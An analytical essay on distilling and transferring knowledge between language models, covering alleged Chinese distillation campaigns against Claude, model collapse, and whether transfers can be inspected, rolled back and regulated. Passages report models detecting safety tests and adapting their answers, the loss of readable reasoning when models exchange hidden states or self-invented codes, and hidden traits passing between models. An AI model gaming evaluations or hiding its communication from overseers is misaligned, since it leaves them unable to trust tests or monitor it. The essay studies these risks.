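According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions that an intermediate version of R1 had written and that had passed a check. The student solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for the same base model after a long run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without a teacher.

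DeepSeek also used these examples to retrain its own large base model. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model, or a fresh copy of it, trains on a selection of its own answers. The selection adds information the model did not supply, namely which answers were right.

Teacher models write many kinds of training material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model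 on them to organise such teams.

A student that trains only on other people's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student write answers and the teacher supply probabilities for every token of them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, use a version that mixes both kinds of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D(y,x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y \sim p_S}\big[D(\hat y,x)\big].$$

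Here $y$ is an answer from the dataset, $\hat y$ is an answer the student wrote, $\lambda$ is the share of student-written text, and $D$ is the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, averaged over the tokens of an answer. If the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", the teacher's probabilities at that point favour "56", so the loss is high at the wrong token. A reward for the final answer would indicate that there was an error without locating it.

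Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Distillation raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% in 17,920. The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which had already been through reinforcement learning.

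Merging is the main way to transfer knowledge between models without passing it through their outputs. Cohere reported in 2025 that it made Command A by training several specialists from a common base and merging their weights. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi instead trained specialists by reinforcement learning and then used them all to teach one student through on-policy distillation.

### Distillation helps most when data is scarce

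Liu and colleagues tested when a student model benefits from having a teacher. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Tulu 3, a collection of 939,000 instructions with responses, and used it to teach Llama students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Other students trained only on the written responses. They varied the amount of data from 10,000 examples to the full set, always giving teacher and student the same examples, and averaged the scores over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions.

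Below about 80,000 examples, distillation consistently did better, by up to 5 percentage points at 10,000. The distilled students had first received the same ordinary fine-tuning as the others, so extra training may explain part of their lead. On the full dataset, the advantage disappeared. The largest student scored 51.57 after ordinary fine-tuning, 51.52 after distillation, and 50.53 after training on complete answers sampled from the teacher.

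The researchers suggest that with enough data, the student can learn most of what the teacher knows from the written responses. But the teacher scored 66.41, almost 15 points more than any of these students, so it still had abilities that they lacked. More likely, the teacher's outputs on these examples added little to what the responses already contained, or a model a ninth of the teacher's size could not use what they added. When the researchers switched to a stronger teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had learned from much more data and from human feedback, the student gained about 4 points even on the full dataset.

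Distillation also beat ordinary fine-tuning on three narrow tasks with about 1,000 training examples each: translating between Assamese and English, summarising dialogues and answering school science questions. Sending concepts directly, instead of examples, would be most useful in cases like these, where examples are few.

### The dispute over rivals' outputs

The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 both companies accused Chinese laboratories of using their outputs this way. Yusuf Mahmood quotes an OpenAI memo in his testimony to a US House committee. The memo accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate, cites the same memo and reports by Google and Anthropic.

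Anthropic published the most detailed figures. It attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three laboratories, using internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the number of exchanges, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes the targets.

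| Accused laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

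According to Anthropic, some of these requests from DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Others had it grade answers against a set of criteria, and the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A teacher model can therefore supply tasks, worked steps and tests, as well as answers, through an ordinary question-and-answer interface.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named the same four companies, as well as StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports their allegation that Moonshot distilled 18 American models. The agencies argued that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, but accepted that developers also use it legitimately. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory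 names six Chinese AI firms*, they added that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Their strongest statement about the Chinese state's role was "likely with Chinese government awareness".

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's account of the advisory, so the replies have come mostly from Chinese officials. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. After US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some outside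 experts were also unconvinced, citing a lack of evidence and the model's own technical innovations.

The US has so far responded mostly with warnings, talks and information sharing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share intelligence with American AI companies. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side was open to acting on theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. The September advisory recommended that providers subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, which would also affect ordinary customers suspected by mistake. Export controls on chips do not cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June. On 16 November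 the US announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

The two sides disagree most about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published evidence cannot settle this. Anthropic's request counts show that someone collected outputs on a huge scale, but they don't measure what a model learned from them. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the model with the same model trained without those outputs, much like the receiver-only control in PACT-Check.

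### How fast capability spreads through outputs

The best evidence on speed comes from MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic discovered while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. A well-organised developer can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs within a day and gather tens of millions of them in weeks. Neither figure includes training time, so it is less clear how long the student then takes to acquire the skill.

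A useful collection of model answers can also be small. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because one expensive query to a strong model yields an example that a developer can reuse many times.

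These students picked up selected skills. Distillation does not reproduce everything a leading model can do, and Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. But distillation works on closed models, while most of the direct methods would be of little use to a rival trying to copy one. Those methods would mainly help a company transfer skills among its own models, or anyone working with open-weight models.

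### A model of the development cycle

Sorte's proposal for self-improving model ecosystems assumes that quicker transfer would let models improve one another quickly. A simple calculation shows how far that could go. Suppose that each cycle of improvement takes one unit of time, of which a fraction $f$ goes into transferring skills between models. The rest goes into finding improvements, testing them and everything else. If transfer becomes $s$ times faster, the cycle takes $(1-f) + f/s$, so progress speeds up by

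$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In a 100-day cycle with 20 days of transfer, making transfer ten times faster saves 18 days.

| Share of the cycle spent on transfer | Speed-up if transfer is 10 times faster | Speed-up if transfer takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The same formula applies if the constraint is computing power instead of time. If $f$ is the share of computing spent on transfer, the formula gives the number of cycles a developer can run with the computing power that one cycle used to need.

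The formula overstates the benefit of faster transfer if transfer happens in parallel with other work. A company can distil last month's model for its customers while its researchers develop the next one, and speeding up that distillation would not make the next model arrive sooner. The formula understates the benefit if fast transfer changes how people organise the work. If a company combines its results every six months, a discovery made at a random time takes three months on average to reach other models. Exchanging results every day would remove nearly all of that delay, but would leave less time to check each update.

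### Evidence for the size of f

Alibaba's GPU hours give a rough estimate of $f$. If a cycle consisted of one reinforcement-learning run of 17,920 GPU hours and one distillation run of 1,800, $f$ would be about 0.09, and instant transfer would speed up the cycle by at most 10%. Training a larger teacher would take more hours of reinforcement learning, which would lower $f$. Distilling into ten students of the same size would raise $f$ to about 0.5, but those runs could happen in parallel.

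Company-wide figures also suggest a small share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists the steps in the company's research process: designing improvements, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrating the ideas that work into a core training run. Only the last is close to transfer. The list is weak evidence about $f$ because OpenAI gives no separate figure for distillation, but it shows that a cycle includes much besides transfer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most of the computing budget at AI laboratories goes into experiments. Unless many of those experiments are distillation runs, $f$ is below 0.5 when measured by computing use, and the maximum speed-up is less than 2.

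By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But the company expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, because computing power is limited and the tasks hardest to automate come to take up more of researchers' time. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

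OpenAI published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports its main results: agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to calculate how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a length 33 times that for work inside OpenAI. The work surrounding transfer is speeding up too, though unevenly. If it speeds up more than transfer does, $f$ will rise and faster transfer will matter more.

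Any computing power that faster transfer saved would probably go into other research. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing to other models.

### Pooling what identical copies learn

Transfer only spreads knowledge that some model already has, but a group of models can still learn faster than one if its members gather different experience. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 2015 distillation paper, has argued since 2023 that this gives digital systems a large advantage over people. Thousands of copies of one network can each train on different data, then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People's brains differ, so they must share knowledge through language, which is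 closer to distillation and far slower.

If $n$ copies have the same weights $w$, and copy $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ from its own data, every copy makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose two copies have the weights (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.5. The first computes a gradient of (−2, 0) from chemistry texts and the second computes (0, −4) from legal ones. Both copies move to (1.5, 2), so each now has half of its own change and half of the other's. Copies of a model with 7 billion weights exchange 7 billion numbers in each such step. A single token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits.

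Developers already rely on this to train large models on many processors at once. Because the copies share their weights, they need no alignment map. But adding copies brings diminishing returns. When the copies' data are similar, averaging mainly reduces random error, which falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ copies, so a hundred copies reduce it tenfold. Pooling also uses only experience that the copies already have. If they all need the result of the same month-long experiment, adding more copies doesn't shorten the wait.

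### Combining models that know different things

Models can learn more from one another when their training differs. Suppose that model A can solve 60 of 100 problems and model B can solve 55, and that both can solve 40 of the same problems. Together they can solve 75. After a perfect exchange, each could solve all 75, and a second exchange would add nothing until one of them learned something new.

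Combining knowledge from two sources can produce an answer that neither contained. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers linked fish oil to lower blood viscosity, while another linked high viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, which none of those papers had done. A model that combined the knowledge of two specialists could make many such connections. This is the best argument that better transfer would also help discovery. But Swanson's idea was a hypothesis, and only a trial with patients could test it.

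Models that repeatedly learn from one another will also come to know the same things and probably make many of the same mistakes, which leaves them less to gain from further exchange. The Shanghai researchers in the Reuters review raised a similar concern about companies, warning that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for the makers of stronger models to achieve breakthroughs. Epoch AI points out that laboratories with little computing power can compete by finding more efficient algorithms, as DeepSeek has done, but that testing whether an algorithm works at scale often takes a lot of computing power.

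### Repeated training on model outputs

A group of models that trained only on one another's outputs could also get worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that quality fell over the generations. They called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first, for a simple statistical reason. Take a phrase that makes up one in 1,000 examples, and let each generation learn from 1,000 examples drawn from the previous model. The chance that the phrase is missing from the first sample is

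$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Once the phrase is missing from the training data, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that data cannot bring it back. The probability that the phrase has vanished after ten generations is about 84%.

In the experiment, each generation's data largely replaced the earlier data, which developers have little reason to do. Shumailov and colleagues saw only a minor decline when they kept 10% of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what happens when developers keep all the earlier data and add the new outputs. In a linear model, replacing the data makes the error due to noise grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. When the data accumulates, that error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times its first value. Their experiments with language models and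 image generators showed the same contrast. Accumulating data prevents the decline, but it does not make each generation better than the last.

For improvement, something has to separate good outputs from bad ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass,

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05} \approx 97\%$$

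are right, so a student that trains on them sees much better data than the model produced. DeepSeek's selection of R1's solutions worked on this principle. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding within seconds. To find out whether a new training method works in a large model, researchers still have to train one.

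## Whether direct transfer can be checked, limited and undone

A program can't mark a concept vector or a table of weight changes right or wrong the way it can mark a mathematics answer. To control what models transfer to one another, people need to know whether they can read what one model sends, trace its source, test its effect, block it and reverse it. Few experiments have tested any of this directly, so the answers are mostly inferred from studies that measured something else, such as accuracy or steering.

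### Four channels compared

| Can people... | Text examples | Weight edits | Concept vectors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read it? | Yes, although ordinary-looking text can carry a hidden trait | No, because it is a table of unlabelled numbers | Partly, if the label is accurate | No, and one message may contain millions of numbers |
| trace its source? | Partly, through logs and watermarks, but people copy and mix datasets | Yes for a separate file, but rarely after merging | Yes, if the vector stays in a signed file | Only if the system logs every exchange |
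| test its effect? | Only by training a student on it | Yes, by comparing the model with and without the edit | Yes, by switching the vector on and off | Only for the current prompt, because each prompt produces new states |
| block it? | Yes, before training, if someone recognises the problem | Yes, by not installing the edit | Yes, by not adding the vector | Yes, by disconnecting the bridge |
| reverse it? | Usually only by restoring an older copy of the student or retraining it | Yes, if the edit is on record and no one has trained the model since | Yes, by no longer adding the vector | Yes, by deleting the cache, although any answers already given remain |

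Text is the easiest channel to read but the hardest to reverse. Even so, one person would need almost seven years of full-time work to read the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller student models, at one minute per example. Software can screen text much faster, but it would find nothing in a list of numbers that passes on a preference for owls.

When a student trains on the text, each example slightly changes many of its weights, so there is no separate part to remove afterwards. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. They must disclose and justify such cases.

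Weight edits and concept vectors are hard to interpret but easy to remove while they are kept separate from the rest of the model. After merging, they are no longer easy to remove, because the merged model contains no record of how much each one contributed. For example, if a weight has risen by 1.2, one adapter could have added 0.8 and another 0.4, or each could have added 0.6.

When models transfer hidden states, the main concern is the bridge, which remains after the cache is gone. Disconnecting it stops the sender's messages and removes whatever the bridge learned in training.

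### What a signature proves

Sorte's M2KT relies on signatures, tests and rollback to keep transfers safe. To sign a packet, the teacher's owner uses a secret key to compute a number from it, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Changing a single entry in the packet makes the check fail. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the key holder signed exactly this packet, but its contents could still be harmful, because an owner who doesn't know about a fault in the teacher will sign faulty packets.

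Sorte adds an optional broker, which would check each packet's origin, integrity and safety before passing it on. The proposal also has a safety loss that penalises concepts outside an approved set, using toxicity detectors, measures of bias or anomaly scores. Sorte writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} = \sum_k \text{Penalty}(c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the teacher's vector for concept $k$. The formula does not contain $\theta$, the only numbers that the algorithm trains, so training can't lower this loss. The penalty could still serve as a filter that rejects bad packets, but it judges concepts one at a time and would miss any harm that came from a combination. Sorte reports no test of the broker, the filter or the rollback.

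### What a passed test proves

Tests find only the faults that they sample. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent trials contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. An engineer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions a day would fail 10,000 times a day. The upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

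This calculation assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with hidden preferences, a student with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves almost four times as often under the default system prompt as with an empty one. Someone who tested only with the empty prompt would have missed most of the effect, however many trials they ran.

The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. If so, even a very large number of successful trials is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Monitoring the model during use cannot fully replace testing, because the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming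 harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Updates can also interact. Sorte lists as an advantage that engineers could combine packets from several teachers, but two updates that each pass their tests may cause a fault together. A model with 100 updates has 4,950 pairs, so testing every pair would take a lot of computation, and some faults might appear only when three or more updates are combined.

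### What rollback leaves behind

Sorte's rollback restores only the alignment layer. Sorte's pilot also trained an auxiliary head, and a rollback would have left that head as trained.

A late rollback is harder, because the model may have trained on other material since the edit. Suppose a weight is 2 and an edit raises it to 3. Later training on other data moves it to 2.5, which is the best value for that data whatever the starting point. Subtracting the edit then gives 1.5, but the weight would have ended at 2.5 without the edit. To undo the edit properly, an engineer has to restore a copy from before it and repeat the later training. Each copy takes fairly little storage, about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, but repeating the training may take a lot of computation.

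Rollback also affects only one model. If the student wrote training examples for other models before anyone found the fault, those examples still exist and the other models may have learned from them.

### An illustration of how a defect could spread

Suppose each model teaches $k$ others, and the checks on each student miss a defect with probability $m$. One defective model then leads to $km$ new ones on average. The average number of new cases in round $g$ is $(km)^g$, which grows each round if $km$ exceeds 1. This illustrates the risk but is not a forecast, because no one appears to have measured $k$ or $m$ in a real group of models.

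| Students per model | Chance that checks miss the defect | Average new cases per defective model | Average new cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Improving the checks and limiting the number of students per model are therefore partly interchangeable. If checks miss 10% of defects, a rule that no model may teach more than nine others keeps $km$ below 1. These figures are averages, and chance matters while few models have the defect. In the third row, a defect that starts in one model still has about an 18% chance of dying out without further intervention.

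The calculation assumes that:

- a defective teacher always passes on the defect unless a check catches it;
- each student is a new model that no one else has taught;
- no one discovers the defect later and repairs the models;
- every check has the same chance of missing the defect, independently of the others.

The first assumption is often too pessimistic. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences hidden in number lists did not reliably pass between models with different starting weights. If a defect passes to a student with probability $t$, it grows only when $kmt$ exceeds 1.

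The last assumption is too optimistic if everyone uses the same tests. A miss rate of 10% could mean that the tests catch nine kinds of defect every time and never catch the tenth. With five students per model, the tenth kind would reach 5 new models, then 25, then 125, even though defects spread to only 0.5 new models per model on average. Using different tests at different stages would reduce this danger.

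Faster transfer shortens each round without changing $km$, which leaves less time to discover a defect as it spreads. If new cases double every round, they reach 1,024 per round after ten months when models teach one another monthly, and after ten days when they do so daily.

### Whether sending concepts would make control easier

The argument that direct transfer can be checked is that a labelled concept is easier to inspect than millions of weights. The best evidence for this is Puri and colleagues' Atlas-Alignment, which uses one model's labelled features to search others. In one example, they took features related to secrets and deception from the labelled model and found two matching features in a Llama model. A larger test covered 454 features of a Llama model, all with descriptions that had passed a reliability check. The correct feature nearly always came first, with a mean reciprocal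 rank of 0.97 (1 means first place every time). Puri and colleagues estimate that reusing labels makes a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper to interpret.

Engineers could use such labels to screen a packet before installing it. They could also run the same probes on every model in a group. If a vector or adapter caused problems, they could remove it, which is much easier than retraining a student to undo the effects of bad text.

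However, the labels are less reliable for judging individual texts. Puri and colleagues used converted concepts to rank texts by how strongly each one involved a concept, and compared the results with the labelled model's own ranking. Average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for random rankings. Roughly, fewer than half of the texts a reviewer had read while working down the list would be real matches, so a monitor built this way would raise many false alarms. Lee and Kondor's probe for jailbreaking also lost most of its accuracy when they converted it for another model, although their toxicity probe worked well.

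A label may also leave out part of what a vector does. In the vector (1, 0.1), for example, the first number stands for "addition" and the second has no label. The vector's cosine similarity with the pure "addition" direction is 0.995, so the label looks almost perfect. But adding ten times this vector also moves the hidden state by a full unit in the unlabelled direction. Labels are probably least complete for abilities that are new to the labelled model, and these abilities most need inspection.

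The case against direct transfer is that models that exchange vectors or hidden states leave no text for people to read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets people look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Replacing written messages between models with hidden states is one such decision. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities should not make AI harder to scrutinise.

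Sorte's plans for future work would make this problem worse. One is to let models develop their own compressed codes for sending knowledge. A person could read the label "addition" on a packet, but would need a translation of a code the models had invented, and would have to trust that translation.

Direct transfer is easier to check when concepts supplement text rather than replace it, because a developer can then read the written exchanges as well as inspect the labelled vectors. If the developer drops the text to save time, only the vectors are left, and the tools for interpreting them are still much less dependable than reading.

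### Records of which model taught which

To repair a group of models, engineers have to know which ones a faulty teacher could have affected. Suppose model A teaches B and C, C teaches D, and B and D are merged into a new model, E. If a fault arose in C, engineers should check D and E but not A or B. If no one recorded that C taught D, they would not know to check either D or E. A complete record narrows the search, but engineers still have to test whether each descendant inherited the fault.

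Sorte's packets contain part of such a record. Their metadata lists the teacher, a timestamp, the domain the teacher trained on and confidence scores. Tracing a fault further back would require each packet to refer to the teacher's own teachers as well. Sorte suggests a standard packet format with signatures and safety annotations, which would make it easier for different developers to share records.

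Some records of this kind already exist. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, lets them state which model they started from and whether they fine-tuned it, merged it or added an adapter. In the EU, companies must publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. In its July 2025 template for this summary, the Commission asks them to name any earlier model they modified and the models that generated synthetic training data. Providers of open-weight models must publish the summary too, although they are exempt from some other documentation. Both kinds of record depend on developers telling the truth, and a company that used a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms has a reason to hide it.

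Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated text, could provide independent evidence. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that training on watermarked text leaves traces in the student. With access to the student's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the EU's watermarking obligations for AI-generated content apply from 2 December 2026. They are meant to show that a machine produced the content, so a mark need not identify the model. Watermarks in text also provide no evidence about transfers that use vectors or weight edits.

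### How the law treats distilled, merged and modified models

Several laws apply the most scrutiny to models based on how much computing was used to train them. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, whereas capabilities are hard to measure in advance. But transfer makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability, because a student can acquire a skill with much less computing than its teacher needed.

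According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The company behind such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's and New York's laws on frontier models set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

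| How a developer made the model | EU guidelines | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Count the student's training and the computing that generated any non-public training data, but not the training of the teacher | Counts the student's training, with no special rule for distillation |
| Merging | Count the training of all the models that went into the merger | Has no special rule, but counts "material modifications" |
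| Modifying an existing model | Treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change took more than a third of the original training computing | Adds the computing for the change to that of the original training |

The EU rules treat distillation and merging differently. Suppose a teacher took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. Training a student takes $5 \times 10^{24}$, and the teacher uses another $10^{24}$ to write the student's training data. The student's total is $6 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the threshold, even if it learns most of what the teacher can do. Now suppose a base model took $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a company uses another $2 \times 10^{24}$ to train each of two specialists from it, then merges them. The merged model's total is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold, although the merging itself took almost no computation.

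The guidelines do not mention concept vectors or weight edits converted from another model. The European Commission asks companies to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, so the computing used to fine-tune the source model might count. But converting and installing Park and Cho's least-squares edits took only seconds, far less than a third of the computing used for the original training, so someone who installed one would not become the provider of a new model.

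The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could cover a strong student model, but only after someone has noticed how capable it is. The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as some in medicine and employment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its provider under these rules. This depends on the system's purpose, so it can apply no matter how little computing the modification took.

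New York's frontier AI law at first covered distillation directly. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the version signed in December 2025 applied to any model distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of computing. The original State Senate text also required companies to test whether someone could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. In March 2026 the state replaced the December version with one much closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the change removed the distillation clause and a requirement for annual independent audits.

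There was a reasonable case for removing the clause, since distillation is routine and many students are far less capable than their teachers. But the law can now exempt a student that is nearly as capable as a frontier model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is still a frontier model because the original training counts, while a new student trained on the same model's outputs is one only if its own training exceeds $10^{26}$ operations.

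The law also leaves companies to decide when a frontier model has been "substantially modified". They must publish a report before or when they release such a version, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. A company could base that decision on the amount of computing used, on test results or on whether the model had gained skills from another model, but only the last two would reliably detect a transfer that took little computing.

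Rules about access to a model's outputs, such as terms of service, do not apply to a company that moves skills among its own models, or to anyone who takes skills from open-weight models whose licences allow it.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Models inside a company could teach one another many times before any release. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If models exchanged updates daily, about 90 rounds of teaching could take place between summaries.
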